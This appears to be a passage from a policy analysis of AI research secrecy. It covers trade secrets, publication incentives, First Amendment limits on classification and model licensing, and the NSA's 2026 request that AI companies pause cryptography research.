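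Trade secrecy suits most training methods better than patents do. A patent application normally becomes public after 18 months, and a patent's owner can't easily tell whether a competitor is using the method inside a private data centre. A trade secret requires no registration or fee and lasts as long as the company can keep it. However, employees who leave can take secrets with them. In September 2025 Elon Musk's xAI sued OpenAI, accusing it of hiring xAI's staff to obtain secrets, which OpenAI denied. Competitors can also copy some of a model's abilities by training their own model on its outputs, known as distillation, without learning how its developer trained it.

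### Who would lose something

A journal or conference could refuse papers based on training runs that broke safety rules, but this would do little to deter a frontier developer. The earlier inequality for drug approval, qV > c, applies here with V as the value of publication. If a paper is worth $1 million to the developer and compliance costs $200 million, the developer is better off breaking the rules even if refusal is certain.

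Publishing helps AI companies recruit researchers who care about their academic reputation, but the companies can post papers on their own websites instead of in journals. Doctors trust a medical journal more than a drug company's advertising, whereas someone choosing an AI model can try it.

Academics would feel the loss much more. A doctoral student needs accepted papers to get a job, so a large conference could change how students work. In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the biggest AI conferences, required authors to discuss the possible social effects of their research. But few academics can afford a training run large enough to worry a government, so a publication rule would mostly apply to people who pose less danger. The main exception is work on methods, since a university could discover a cheaper way to train a dangerous model.

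Companies that release open weights would also lose users and influence if this form of publication were banned, so a ban would affect them more than being refused permission to publish a paper. A frontier developer that keeps both its methods and its weights private already behaves much as a secrecy rule would require.

### Free speech

People who want to publish could challenge an American secrecy rule in court. Mark, of the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, and Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, consider restrictions sound policy but expect the First Amendment to make some much harder to defend than others. Both organizations are concerned with dangers from advanced AI.

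Mark and Scher think a scheme to classify AI research would lead to a classic prior restraint, a government ban on speech before it happens, which courts presume to be unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Mark and Scher take from that case the test that a ban is allowed only if publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. The judge in the *Progressive* case thought that an article about the hydrogen bomb could meet a test of this kind, but his decision does not bind other courts. When Mark and Scher's analysis appeared in September 2025, they saw no demonstrated AI catastrophe that the government could cite.

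The government might find it easier to block publication of a specific finding than of a general training method. Publishing an attack that would break the encryption protecting bank transfers comes closer to causing direct and immediate damage than publishing a paper on making models learn faster. The government would still have to prove the danger, and might have to reveal some of the secret in court to do so.

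Mark and Scher think a licence to release a model is more likely to survive a court challenge. They classify it as an administrative prior restraint, which courts may accept with four safeguards: clear standards, prompt decisions, access to a court, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. If the licensing test does not depend on the content of the model's output, the government needs to show only that the rule is substantially related to an important interest. If the test does depend on content, for example whether the model gives instructions for making a biological weapon, the government must show that the rule is narrowly drawn to serve a compelling interest.

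They find some support for the stricter standard in a 2010 case, in which the Supreme Court let the government forbid a group from teaching peaceful dispute resolution to designated terrorist organisations, without proof that those organisations planned an imminent attack. Courts might likewise take into account the danger from a released model before anyone has misused it.

Courts may treat code and weights differently under the First Amendment. Mark and Scher expect it to protect training algorithms because engineers write and discuss them, though perhaps less strongly in a company than in a university. They compare weights to object code, because weights instruct a machine and nobody reads them parameter by parameter. An opponent could argue that a language model exists to produce expression, so its functional and expressive parts are inseparable. The Supreme Court has not decided the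 question.

They argue that existing law could not support either a classification scheme or a general licence, so Congress would have to authorise either one. They also expect AI secrecy to be harder to enforce than nuclear secrecy, because a leaked method would be useful to people without special materials or facilities.

### The NSA and AI cryptography

The NSA's old dispute with cryptographers resumed in 2026. While testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI each discovered that some of the mathematics protecting the internet was weaker than people had thought, and both told the government. In early December, *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research.

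Accounts of what followed differ. *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters story published by The Jerusalem Post, cited two unnamed sources who said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all paused their research. Google's had nearly stopped in November, and one source said Anthropic's had been on hold since October. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether every company had complied. It also reported that the companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power, and that intelligence officials feared China might steal the work.

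In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the government's new "post-quantum" encryption standards. They also said that they had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. Both planned to move their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027. The statement did not mention a pause.

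According to The Jerusalem Post, the NSA was considering security clearances for people who do sensitive cryptography work at AI companies, a first look at significant findings, and limits on what commercial users can ask models to do. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. OpenAI's Sam Altman said the government was right to decide how such work proceeds and who sees the results.

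*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) accepts careful disclosure but objects to slowing the research itself. Shafi Goldwasser won the Turing Award and co-founded a company that sells encryption products. She argues that codes earn trust by surviving attacks, and that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. The companies' statement cites her in support of continued testing. GCHQ's experience in the 1970s also supports her, since others soon rediscovered what it had kept secret.

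If rivals are several months behind, a short pause in research could let banks and governments replace vulnerable systems before anyone else finds the attack. A pause also leaves fewer results for spies to steal, which a ban on publication does not. A long pause is harder to justify, because foreign researchers could catch up while American defenders remained unaware of other weaknesses.

The NSA's position is stronger than it was in 1977 because it has to persuade only a few companies, which sell to the government and have little wish to publish an attack, rather than a whole academic field. The companies also saw in June that officials could shut down a model with an export letter. VandeHei reports that the NSA sometimes slows unreleased models and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several, though he does not name them. Still, none of the secrecy laws described above clearly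 lets the government order a company to stop privately funded mathematics. The Atomic Energy Act covers nuclear data, and the Invention Secrecy Act applies only when there is a patent application.

### The five tests applied to publication and patents

| Test | Publication or a patent as a reward | Rules against disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Need | Strong for academics and useful to drug companies; weak for frontier developers | Researchers can often continue without publishing, so secrecy need not stop the work |
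| Visibility | Good, because authors and inventors come forward, but often incomplete | Good for patent applications, poor for research that a company keeps private |
| Denial | A journal can refuse a paper, but the author can publish elsewhere | Officials can forbid disclosure within constitutional limits, but cannot recall a published finding |
| Timing | After the research, unless the rule requires early registration | Usually after the discovery; a voluntary pause can act earlier |
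| Reach | Authors anywhere who want the journal's approval | Nuclear data and patent applications in the United States, whoever paid for the work; little hold on researchers abroad |

Secrecy also removes independent scrutiny, which trial registration was meant to strengthen. Independent cryptographers would normally test a reported weakness, find any errors in the report and judge how urgently people should act. While the methods stay secret, the public must rely on the companies that made the discovery and an agency whose work includes breaking codes.
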